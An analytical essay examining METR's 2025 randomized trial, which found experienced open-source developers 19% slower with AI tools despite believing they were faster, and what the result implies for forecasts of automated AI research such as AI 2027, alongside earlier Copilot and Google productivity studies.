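# Developer productivity trials and the case against near-term automation of AI research

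## Why coding trials bear on forecasts of automated AI research

In the first half of 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial of AI tools with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use the tools, but they thought the tools had cut their time by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

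Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers within a few years, and they expect programming to speed up first. A productivity trial with programmers is therefore a rough test of the first step in their forecasts.

### From faster coding to faster research

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, three months before METR's result. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to help with AI research. The systems write code, so researchers run experiments and find better training methods sooner. They use those methods to build the next system, which is better at writing code and at much else. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described this loop to Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that more capable systems speed up the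 research that makes them more capable. In the scenario, the loop takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

For the early part of the loop, "AI 2027" projects that by early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better training methods, as distinct from more computing power) runs 50% faster than it would without AI. It calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that one week of research with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so a company could double its coding speed and still fall well short of doubling its progress.

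In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a more careful model, the *AI Futures Model*, which splits the chain into three stages. In the first, AI systems automate coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. In the second, they catch up with the best humans in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, the systems improve themselves without human researchers. The model does not assume that each doubling of capability then comes sooner than the last, partly because faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for computing power.

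The trial bears more directly on AI research acceleration than on AI research automation. Acceleration is faster progress in AI capabilities caused by the use of AI in research, however many humans are still at work, and it can exist for years without automation. Automation means that AI systems do the work of researchers and engineers with little or no human labour.

To put dates on these stages, forecasters need a trend to extend. For most of 2025 they favoured METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have already been timed on, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When the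 trial came out, *AI Promised Faster Coding. This Study Disagrees* (Perrigo, 2025) reported METR's estimate that the length of task was doubling every seven months. By December the AI Futures Project estimated the more recent doubling time at about four months.

Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale has no natural unit, so forecasters mostly care about how fast scores rise. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year.

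Both measures describe what a model achieves on test tasks, but the causal chain starts from how much the model speeds up a team of engineers, which neither measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, complained of this gap in December 2025. He wrote that a good study of coding uplift (the gain in coding output from having AI) every six months for the past few years would have given him a much better trend to extend than time horizons. By the summer of 2026 his group had made coding uplift its preferred input, reasoning that one can roughly guess how much uplift full automation of coding would imply, whereas nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to it.

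METR had this use in mind from the start. In an email to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, it said it partly wanted to learn how close the field might be to "automating the role of an AI lab research engineer". The email, quoted in Marcus (2025), *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, also mentions an easier method that people often propose, which is to ask employees of AI companies how much faster they feel, but METR wanted a better one. METR (2026) later called the effect of AI tools on developers "an important input to AI R&D acceleration".

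### The sceptical argument

If coding speed is an input and the best measurement of it came out negative, an argument against near-term automation follows quite naturally:

1. Before AI systems automate AI research, they should give skilled engineers large gains in speed.
2. The best experiment on skilled engineers found a loss.
3. Reports of large gains are mostly self-reports, and the same experiment showed that self-reports are unreliable.

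So AI systems are less likely to automate AI research in the near term than forecasters had supposed.

The numbered form of the argument is a reconstruction. Steve Newman came closest to it in print with *Not So Fast* (2025), published the day the trial came out. He concluded from the measured slowdown that the significant feedback loops in AI progress "may be farther away than anticipated", and he openly doubted enthusiastic reports from inside AI companies. He did not state the first premise, though his conclusion needs something like it. He also said that nobody should read the paper as debunking a software explosion of the kind described in *AI 2027*. He therefore held a weak form of the argument, in which the explosion may come later but is not ruled out.

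Marcus wrote that if the finding was general and others could replicate it, it was a serious blow to the flagship use of generative AI. This heavily conditional claim is about the value of a product, and he did not extend it to the automation of research. He offers support for the premises about the measured productivity loss and the untrustworthy self-reports, but none for the inference from them to research.

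The premise that large gains come first has some support from the other camp. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on *AI 2027* in Newman's newsletter, treats it as a requirement of the scenario that AI massively accelerate its own development. Early speedups also matter considerably in the forecasters' own calculations. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, about two years of the delay in its forecast came from a weaker effect of AI on research in the years before full coding automation. The group attributed the change mainly to better modelling, not to new data.

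### What the experiment can establish

METR's trial is credible because it was randomized. Developers listed their tasks first, and METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether each task would allow or forbid AI. The coin flip is unrelated to how hard a task is or how well the developer knows that part of the code, so over many tasks the two groups are alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. Comparing tasks where developers chose to use AI with tasks where they did not would be less reliable. Developers use AI when they expect it to help, perhaps on easy tasks or in unfamiliar code, so a difference in times could come from the tasks rather than the tools.

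Time spent on a task chosen before randomization is also harder to inflate than the measures used in several earlier studies of real work. Those studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, which reviewers accept or reject). These counts can rise because AI writes wordier code or developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

Randomization makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the study, but it doesn't make those tasks typical of programming, let alone of programming at an AI company. METR also couldn't hide from the developers whether they were using AI, as a drug trial can with a placebo. Newman raises this point and thinks the researchers looked hard enough for the resulting biases, which seems reasonable.

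The trial covered 246 tasks, and another 246 would, by chance, have given a somewhat different figure. For the 2025 result, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in completion time. The method used to compute such an interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of an experiment. Zero is only just outside the interval, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is moderate. The evidence against a large gain is much stronger, because a 20% saving is far outside it. The sceptical argument needs only the claim that skilled engineers did not speed up much, which is the part the trial supports best. However, the interval accounts only for chance variation, and not for the difference between these projects and the code that an AI company's engineers write.

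### Converting time into speed

Studies report the effect of AI sometimes as a change in time and sometimes as a multiple of speed, and the figures are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A speedup factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, or 1 ÷ (1 + change), where "change" is the fractional change in time when AI is used. A factor above 1 means the work was faster with AI. The trial's main result was a 19% increase in time, so its speedup factor is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84.

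| | Change in completion time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84x |
| Ends of the confidence interval | +2% and +39% | 0.98x and 0.72x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |

A percentage change in time produces a different percentage change in speed. Halving the time doubles the speed, while a 50% increase in time lowers the speed by only a third. Newman's "19 percent decrease in productivity" is slightly too strong if productivity means work done per hour, since taking 19% longer multiplies hourly output by 0.84, a decrease of 16%. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that their use of "speedup" and "slowdown" for changes in time is a mild abuse of language.

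On this scale, the developers believed AI had given them a speedup of 1.25x, but the trial measured 0.84x, a slowdown. This is good reason to distrust a survey in which engineers at an AI company report that AI makes them faster, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Newman thinks at least some reports of huge gains are real, and he points out that some work at AI companies, such as coding a small training experiment, suits the tools better than work on a mature codebase does. Engineers there may also have more practice with their own companies' products. The trial removes most of the evidential value of such reports, but it did not measure productivity at AI companies.

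### Assisting a person and replacing one

The trial compared people who could use AI with people who could not, whereas forecasts of automation depend on what AI systems can do without people. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman coder, an older and somewhat more demanding milestone from the project's *Takeoff Forecast*, is a system that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

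The amount of time a tool saves an engineer can be a poor measure of how close it is to replacing them. If a person must check the tool's code line by line, it may save no time, while a more reliable version whose code needs no checking would require none of the person's time. A measured speedup near 1x could therefore come shortly before automation. A tool might also double an engineer's speed for years without ever being able to do the rest of the job alone.

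In a preliminary test, Becker and colleagues ran agents (AI systems that carry out a task on their own over many steps) on several of the codebases from the trial. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the developers had worked with. They often got the core of a task right, but they typically left out important documentation and key tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a human would still have had to finish the work. Models of the generation that saved these developers no time as assistants could therefore already do a fair part of some tasks alone. This counts against treating large assisted gains as a strict precondition of automation, though it is still reasonable to look for such gains as a likely early sign.

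The sceptical argument would count heavily against *AI 2027* only if the lack of a large gain persisted into 2026. METR's data run from February to June 2025, and it described the study as "a snapshot in time (early 2025)", taken on an unusual group of developers. It declined to rule out a rapid change soon. *AI 2027* forecast a multiplier of 1.5 only in early 2026, and its section on mid-2025 describes agents that are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, which is consistent with a developer losing time to one that spring. In February 2026, METR judged it likely that AI tools were speeding developers up more than they had in early 2025, though its new data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

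## The 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers

### Design

METR wanted developers who knew their own code well and still worked on it regularly. It looked for them among its professional contacts, in online forums and on GitHub. Fifty-one people expressed interest through a form, and METR chose about 20 who had contributed a good deal to their projects and had time to take part. Several left early, and METR excluded two whose projects had paused indefinitely and one who had cheated extensively, which left 16 developers.

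On average, the developers had worked on their repository (the shared store of a project's code) for five years and made 1,500 commits, or sets of saved changes, to it. The repositories were about ten years old on average and held 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, two popular machine-learning libraries, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

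Becker and colleagues took each developer through the same steps:

1. The developer listed real pieces of work from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than about two hours.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. METR used the simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on the task.
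4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually while recording the screen. If METR allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none. If it did not, search engines were still permissible but generative AI was not.
5. The developer submitted the result as a pull request, made the changes a reviewer wanted, and reported the working time spent before and after the review.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against bonuses for speed because developers might have earned them by cutting tasks into smaller pieces or lowering their standards. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but this was true both with and without AI, so it should hardly affect the comparison.

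Developers mostly used AI through Cursor, a code editor based on the widely used VS Code. Cursor adds a chat panel and an agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. METR offered developers a subscription to Cursor Pro, the paid version, and held a 30-minute call in which developers had to get the agent to change a file, accept the change and undo it. In the recordings METR later analysed, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of the tasks with AI allowed, the same model in its slower "thinking" mode on 25%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%.

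### From task times to an estimate

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, rather than the published 19%. The figures differ mainly because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the coin flip, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

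To correct for it, Becker and colleagues fit a regression to the natural logarithms of the times:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant α is the intercept, δ describes how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. The regression fits α, β and δ by minimizing the sum of the squared ε terms. Adding β to log T multiplies T by e^β, so the estimated proportional change in completion time is e^β − 1.

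Six invented tasks show how this works.

| Invented task | AI allowed | Forecast without AI (minutes) | Actual time (minutes) | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 2 | no | 60 | 120 | 2.0 |
| 3 | no | 120 | 120 | 1.0 |
| 4 | yes | 60 | 72 | 1.2 |
| 5 | yes | 120 | 72 | 0.6 |
| 6 | yes | 120 | 288 | 2.4 |

The tasks with AI took 60% longer on average (144 minutes against 90), partly because two of the three were large, compared with one of the three without AI. For these numbers the regression gives δ = 1, meaning that actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, so it is enough to compare the ratios in the last column. Averaging their logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three ratios in each group. Without AI the product is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the mean is 1. With AI the product is 1.2 × 0.6 × 2.4 =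 1.728, so the mean is 1.2. So β is log 1.2, or about 0.18, and the estimated change is +20%. This is lower than 60% partly because the regression corrects for difficulty and partly because the logarithms keep task 6, which overran by nearly three hours, from dominating the result.

The correction is valid only if the coin flip could not have influenced the forecasts. Newman points out in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, that developers estimated each task before they knew whether they would have AI. The forecasts were also informative. For tasks without AI, their correlation with actual time was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

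In the real trial, the estimate of β is about 0.17, which gives the +19%. The confidence interval of +2% to +39% extends slightly further above +19% than below it because Becker and colleagues compute the interval for β and then convert its endpoints to percentages.

Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect in four other ways, including the simple ratio, and all gave a slowdown. Early in the study, METR had assigned 25 tasks by a different random scheme, and excluding them gives a slowdown of 20%. Developers reported their own times, which could be inaccurate, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings. This gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks.

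### Where the time went

Labellers watched 143 hours of the recordings and noted, to within about ten seconds, what the developer was doing. After removing recordings with faults, large discrepancies or forbidden AI use, Becker and colleagues had 74 tasks to compare. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle for somewhat longer.

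Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. Because tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, that combined 13% equals about 15% of the time they would have taken without it. Writing prompts added more. On this rough calculation, the 19% slowdown could arise without any spectacular failure if the time saved on writing and searching was too small to offset these overheads. The shares may differ for long tasks, because the labellers began with the shorter recordings.

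Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. A rejected change still takes time to request, read and test, and one developer said he had wasted at least an hour on a single problem before undoing everything and solving it by hand. Accepted code also took work. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

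*Using AI in the development of stdlib*, by Philipp Burckhardt, gives examples from his own tasks. He was one of two participants who worked on stdlib, a large JavaScript library for scientific computing. The agent saved him a few minutes whenever he needed jq, a command-line tool whose syntax he could never remember. It also wrote one rule for the project's automatic style checker almost entirely in one attempt. On another rule it made no progress, and he kept asking it to repair code that he now thinks he should have thrown away. He couldn't get on with other work while the agent was stuck, because he had to watch it.

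### Twenty-one candidate explanations

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism helps explain why access to AI still slowed the work: developers expected to save time, and afterwards believed they had, so they had no reason to stop. Burckhardt admits that he may have been overeager to use AI on every task that allowed it, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor.

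Over-optimism is one of 21 factors that Becker and colleagues examined.

| Judgement | Factors |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the repository; large and complex repositories; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; tasks that grew when AI was available; the order in which developers did tasks; which developers agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first versions of pull requests; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for output; failure to get the best out of the models |
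| Unlikely to contribute (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the choice of outcome measure; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Part of the evidence that familiarity contributed to the slowdown comes from ratings developers gave before the coin flip. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Their comments fit this pattern. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said an agent could not possibly beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

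Repository size and unwritten knowledge are harder to separate from familiarity, because the maintainers of a large, old project know much of it from memory. One developer knew that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual backwards compatibility case. The model had no access to this information, and the developer found such things very hard to explain to it. Burckhardt describes every session with the agent as starting from a blank slate.

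Developers had some sense of where AI would help. They lost no time on the one-third of tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. This suggests that using AI more selectively would have avoided much of the loss. However, Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small to test many subgroups reliably, so these comparisons may point to causes but are not precise measurements.

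The judgements of "unlikely" have stronger support. Some developers used a different editor when they could not use AI, but the slowdown was 24% among those who used comparable editors in both conditions. Labellers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings, and no AI use in about one in six of the recordings where METR allowed it. Both make the two conditions more alike, so they would tend to hide an effect of AI rather than create one.

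### Few developers and a fragile interval

One objection to the trial is that it had only sixteen developers. Burckhardt replies that it compares each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. Differences in skill or typing speed between developers therefore do not bias the comparison, as they might if eight had used AI and the other eight had not.

Sixteen developers is a small sample for drawing conclusions about developers in general. The published interval treats each task as independent evidence, but if AI consistently helps some developers and hinders others, a different sixteen might have given a different average. Becker and colleagues tried a method that allows for this by repeatedly resampling developers from the sixteen, then tasks for each developer, and got a somewhat wider interval. The published interval stops only two percentage points short of zero,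 so a wider one could easily include zero.

The evidence against a large speedup still holds despite this. Burckhardt reckons that if AI had really given a 40% speedup, a result this far in the other direction would be astronomically unlikely. The published interval implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.08 for β. If AI had truly cut time by 40%, β would be −0.51, between eight and nine standard errors below the estimate of 0.17. That value would be far outside even an interval twice as wide.

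Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects on more technical grounds that developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip. One task can slow the next through fatigue or speed it up through practice, whereas the standard theory of randomized trials assumes that tasks do not affect each other. He also objects that the regression assumes AI has the same effect on every developer, which cannot be literally true.

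The order in which developers did their tasks could in principle have biased the result. But tiredness and practice would produce a slowdown only if they affected the two conditions unevenly, for example if developers saved the tasks without AI for the hours when they felt fresh. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not see everyone's whole workflow, so they class task order as a factor with an unclear effect. If developers were slower because they were still learning the tools, the slowdown should fade with practice. It did not fade when Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks that each developer did.

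Recht's complaint about a common effect is less serious. When tasks are randomly assigned to allow AI or not, the regression estimates an average effect even if the true effects vary. They did seem to vary here, since a quarter of the developers were faster with AI. His point does mean that 19% can't be read as a forecast for any one person. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that one participant, Quentin Anthony, cut his completion time by 38%. No developer completed more than 28 tasks, so a figure like his is also very uncertain.

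Recht would prefer a plain summary with the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition. That would not make the tools look better, because the 34% figure comes from the plain comparison of means. He still accepts the broad lesson and writes that people are far too optimistic about productivity gains, though he finds the tools incredibly useful.

### Too little practice with Cursor

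Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Two days after the trial came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he suspected AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that METR had measured developers who were still learning. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI.

Nate Rush replied to him on behalf of Becker and colleagues. More than 90% of the participants had reasonable experience prompting language models, which reviewers had considered the main skill before they saw the result, and most already used VS Code, which Cursor is based on. Some earlier studies had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than these participants, so inexperience cannot easily explain why this trial came out differently. Rush also raised a problem with testing developers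 who have relied heavily on AI instead. They may have become worse at working without it, and that alone could make a trial show a speedup.

The trial's data offer little support for Willison's argument. Developers who already knew Cursor lost about as much time as those who did not, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. His best example also weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that they had misreported their prior experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This developer was slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the most experienced group lowers its estimated speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

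This evidence does not rule out skills that take hundreds of hours to acquire, as Rush conceded. Two developers cannot settle the matter. Burckhardt, who had used AI tools daily for years, doubts that inexperience with Cursor played a major role. Anthony instead attributes the slowdown to attitude, saying that developers treat the models as "a magic bullet" even though they like to call them tools.

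### Time as the only outcome

A developer might reasonably accept a slower tool that makes the work less tiring. Some participants did say that tasks felt easier with AI, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed fully explains their continued use. Recording hours per task reveals little about such benefits. IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes the view that no single metric is right, and mentions a framework, SPACE, that adds satisfaction, communication and other measures. A manager may want to know all of these, but forecasts of research acceleration depend much more narrowly on how much work a team finishes in a given time, so hours per task is a sensible place to start.

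Burckhardt makes the more damaging complaint that METR, by asking for screen recordings and active time on each task, locked developers into a "supervision mode" in which they watched the agent work. Since the study he has switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and now hands it a task and does something else until it finishes. If an agent takes 40 minutes and the developer spends ten minutes describing the task and reviewing the result, only those ten minutes take up the developer's time. The rules did let developers work on several tasks at once, but a developer who is recording one task has little reason to start another. The objection doesn't undermine the measurement for people who sit and watch an agent, but it limits what can be learned from the trial about delegation.

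### Differences in quality and scope

The extra time would have had some benefit if AI led developers to write better code or to do more than the task required. But careless AI code might also pass as finished and take up other people's time later.

METR relied mainly on the projects' own review process to guard against lower-quality work. These repositories had high standards, every participant said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and the reported time includes any repairs after review. Repairs averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious drop in quality with AI when they examined the pull requests. Twenty-seven tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so the researchers used averages for the missing repair times. They also tested extreme assumptions, assigning an hour of repairs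 to the unreviewed tasks in one condition and none to those in the other. This changed the estimated slowdown only to 14% or 23%, depending on which condition was assigned the hour.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI slowed developers down by expanding the scope of their tasks. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. This may reflect larger solutions or just wordier code, and it may also be chance (p = 0.16, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six if AI had no effect). Some developers said they added extras when using AI that they would otherwise have skipped. But developers who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down less than the others, and they should have been slowed down more if larger tasks caused the slowdown.

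Burckhardt suggests a better test, in which experts review pull requests without knowing whether the developer used AI, and researchers track how easy the code is to maintain. METR's trial ended too early to detect code that was quick to write but hard to maintain. But developers were slower with AI even before any later maintenance was counted, so including it would probably not make AI look more useful.

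### Tasks and people left out

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only if developers finish the tasks they are assigned. If they abandoned hard tasks that they had to do without AI, the remaining tasks in that condition would be easier on average, and working with AI would look slower than it was.

Developers did not get to 13 of their tasks, 7 without AI and 6 with it, and the developers who missed none were still 21% slower with AI. They also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, most often because the work had turned out to be too hard. METR asked them about these tasks, reviewed the tasks itself, and concluded that the assigned condition had not been the reason, which is plausible but hard to verify. A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 136 tasks with AI to 110 without about one time in ten, so the shortage of tasks without AI is not alarming, though selective dropping would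 also produce one. The regression partly guards against this by adjusting for any difference in difficulty that the forecasts captured.

Developers also selected tasks before randomisation, because they wrote their own lists knowing that they would lose AI on about half of the tasks. At least one held back work that seemed too important or too daunting to attempt without AI, along with large open-ended projects that were awkward to write up as a task. AI might have saved the most time on that work. Burckhardt points to a possible bias in the other direction, since developers who liked AI may have picked tasks that suited an agent. The two-hour limit favoured small, well-defined tasks, which models handle better than vague ones but which experts also finish quickly. These choices affect only which tasks the 19% is averaged over.

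Developers also choose whether to take part, and those who depend on AI all day have good reason to avoid a study that forbids it half the time. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment in 2025, though one participant later said they would probably skip a future round because of it. When METR began a new trial that August, it found many more developers unwilling to work without AI.

### The population and tools in question

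The 19% slowdown applies to long-standing maintainers doing small, well-defined tasks in large, mature codebases, mostly using Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues write that their results are compatible with substantial speedups in small new projects and in unfamiliar code. Earlier trials on self-contained exercises had found gains.

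METR (2025) says it worried a lot about overgeneralization before publishing. It considered reporting only the gap between what developers expected and what happened, without emphasizing whether AI had made them faster or slower. The alternative was to say that AI "slowed down these developers", where "these" limits the claim to the developers in the trial. METR had extra reason to be careful because it had recently published research showing that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

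The models METR's developers used were close to the best available at the time, but they were soon out of date. IBM quotes one expert who thought the next generation, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, was much better. Burckhardt found that the new models followed instructions much better and could work for longer without interruption, but he still saw mistakes and did not think the dynamics had fundamentally changed. He had changed his way of working at about the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from delegation rather than the models. The models used in the trial might also have been more reliable in a system that ran many attempts in parallel and kept the best one. In normal use, Cursor generates at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) per request.

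For forecasts of automated AI research, how closely the trial's tasks resemble the work of an AI company matters more than the age of the models. In its call for participants, METR welcomed codebases relevant to AI research but did not require them. At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from the machine-learning libraries scikit-learn, Transformers, Flair (for language processing) and GPT-NeoX (for training language models). Even on these tasks, the developers were maintaining public code under strict review, not writing the small training experiments that Newman thinks suit the tools better.

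## Trials and benchmarks that pointed the other way

Before METR's trial, the best-known experiments had found that AI tools saved developers time. Those experiments tested older and weaker tools than METR did, so weak models alone cannot explain why METR found that AI tools slowed developers down. Unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from who took part, what they worked on, how they used the tools, or what counted as a finished task.

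### A small server in JavaScript

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code and whole functions as a developer types. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft Research or GitHub. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot.

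Every participant had to write a toy HTTP server, a short program that reads the text of a web request and returns either the requested file or the right error code. Participants started from a small template and could see, but not change, 12 automatic tests. The clock started when a participant accepted the assignment and stopped at the first submission that passed all 12.

Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 55.8% less time, or a 2.26x speedup. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.27x to about 9x. So the experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but poor evidence of how much. Four people took more than five hours, all without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

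The averages leave out people who never finished. Slightly more of them were in the group without Copilot, so if they were slow programmers, leaving them out would understate how much Copilot helped.

A bigger problem with generalizing from the result is that participants had an incentive to stop as soon as the tests passed. The job paid $160 for finishing within half an hour, and the fee fell in steps to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Nobody had to maintain the program afterwards, and Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality. A simple web server is also a standard exercise with many published examples, so the model's training data probably included a good deal of similar code.

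### A larger task at Google

Researchers at Google started from this server task and tried to design one closer to their colleagues' ordinary work. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) recruited 96 of the company's software engineers in June and July 2024. Each engineer received an unfinished code change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that stores log messages from an invented product. This meant searching Google's codebase, writing and editing code, and updating the build and test files. The researchers expected the task to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

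The engineers had all been at Google for at least a year. They knew the editor, the programming language (C++) and something about the task area, but not the code they had to change. Everyone received training on three AI features before the researchers randomly decided who could use them. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, one adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one wrote or changed code from a description in plain English, but none was an agent.

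In the Google trial, engineers with AI took about 21% less time, a speedup of about 1.27x, after adjusting for differences between developers and in how well they knew this kind of task. Paradis and colleagues warn that the confidence interval is large. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how maintainable AI-assisted code is, mentions a 21% speedup that was no longer statistically significant after controlling for proficiency and task familiarity. This is probably the Google result, and if so, the gain is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

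As in the Upwork experiment, a task was complete when its tests passed. Nobody had to get the change through a review.

### Pull requests at three companies

Cui and colleagues ran field experiments on developers' daily work, rather than artificial tasks, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Some developers had access to Copilot and others did not. Across 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, according to the summary by Paradis and colleagues.

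*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites another paper by Cui's group, in which access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Both ranges are below the pooled 26%. The third company may have gained far more, or the two papers may have calculated the effect differently, for example if one counted everyone who was offered Copilot and the other counted only those who used it. Either way, 26% is best treated as a rough figure.

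If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more pull requests would mean 21% less time on each, which happens to match the Google result. Both conditions are doubtful, partly because developers can split their pull requests. But the 26% figure comes from thousands of people doing their real jobs, unlike the results of the two single-task trials.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted work in a large company, reports that the gain in Cui's experiments was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable speedup. These senior developers are the closest match to METR's maintainers, so for comparable people the disagreement is between roughly no effect and a modest loss, not between +26% and −19%.

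### Later studies

Copilot and the Google features mostly offered suggestions while a person wrote code, but by 2025 developers could hand a whole task to an agent. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They recruited regular users of copilot-style assistants and compared such an assistant with an agent. The agent reduced the effort needed to finish tasks and sometimes completed work that participants might not have managed themselves, but users did not always understand what it was doing. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, a company that develops coding agents. The study compared two kinds of AI tool, so it can't show whether either is faster than working without AI.

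*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the controlled experiments as showing speedups of 21–56% on isolated tasks, and contrasts them with METR's slowdown and a public-sector study that found no significant change. Some early studies of code completion also found little or no measurable effect, even though developers liked the tools. METR's follow-up trial, which used newer tools, had problems with who was willing to take part.

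These results would be difficult to combine into one average. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, and a single study typically uses five of them. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet justify a simple claim that holds in every context.

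### Differences that could turn a gain into a loss

| | Peng and colleagues | Paradis and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | Researchers | Researchers | Nobody; ordinary work | Developers, from their own projects |
| Knowledge of the code | New to everyone | New code, familiar company systems | Varied | Five years on the project, on average |
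| Outcome | Time until 12 tests passed | Time on a task that ended when its tests passed | Number of pull requests | Working time, including repairs after review |
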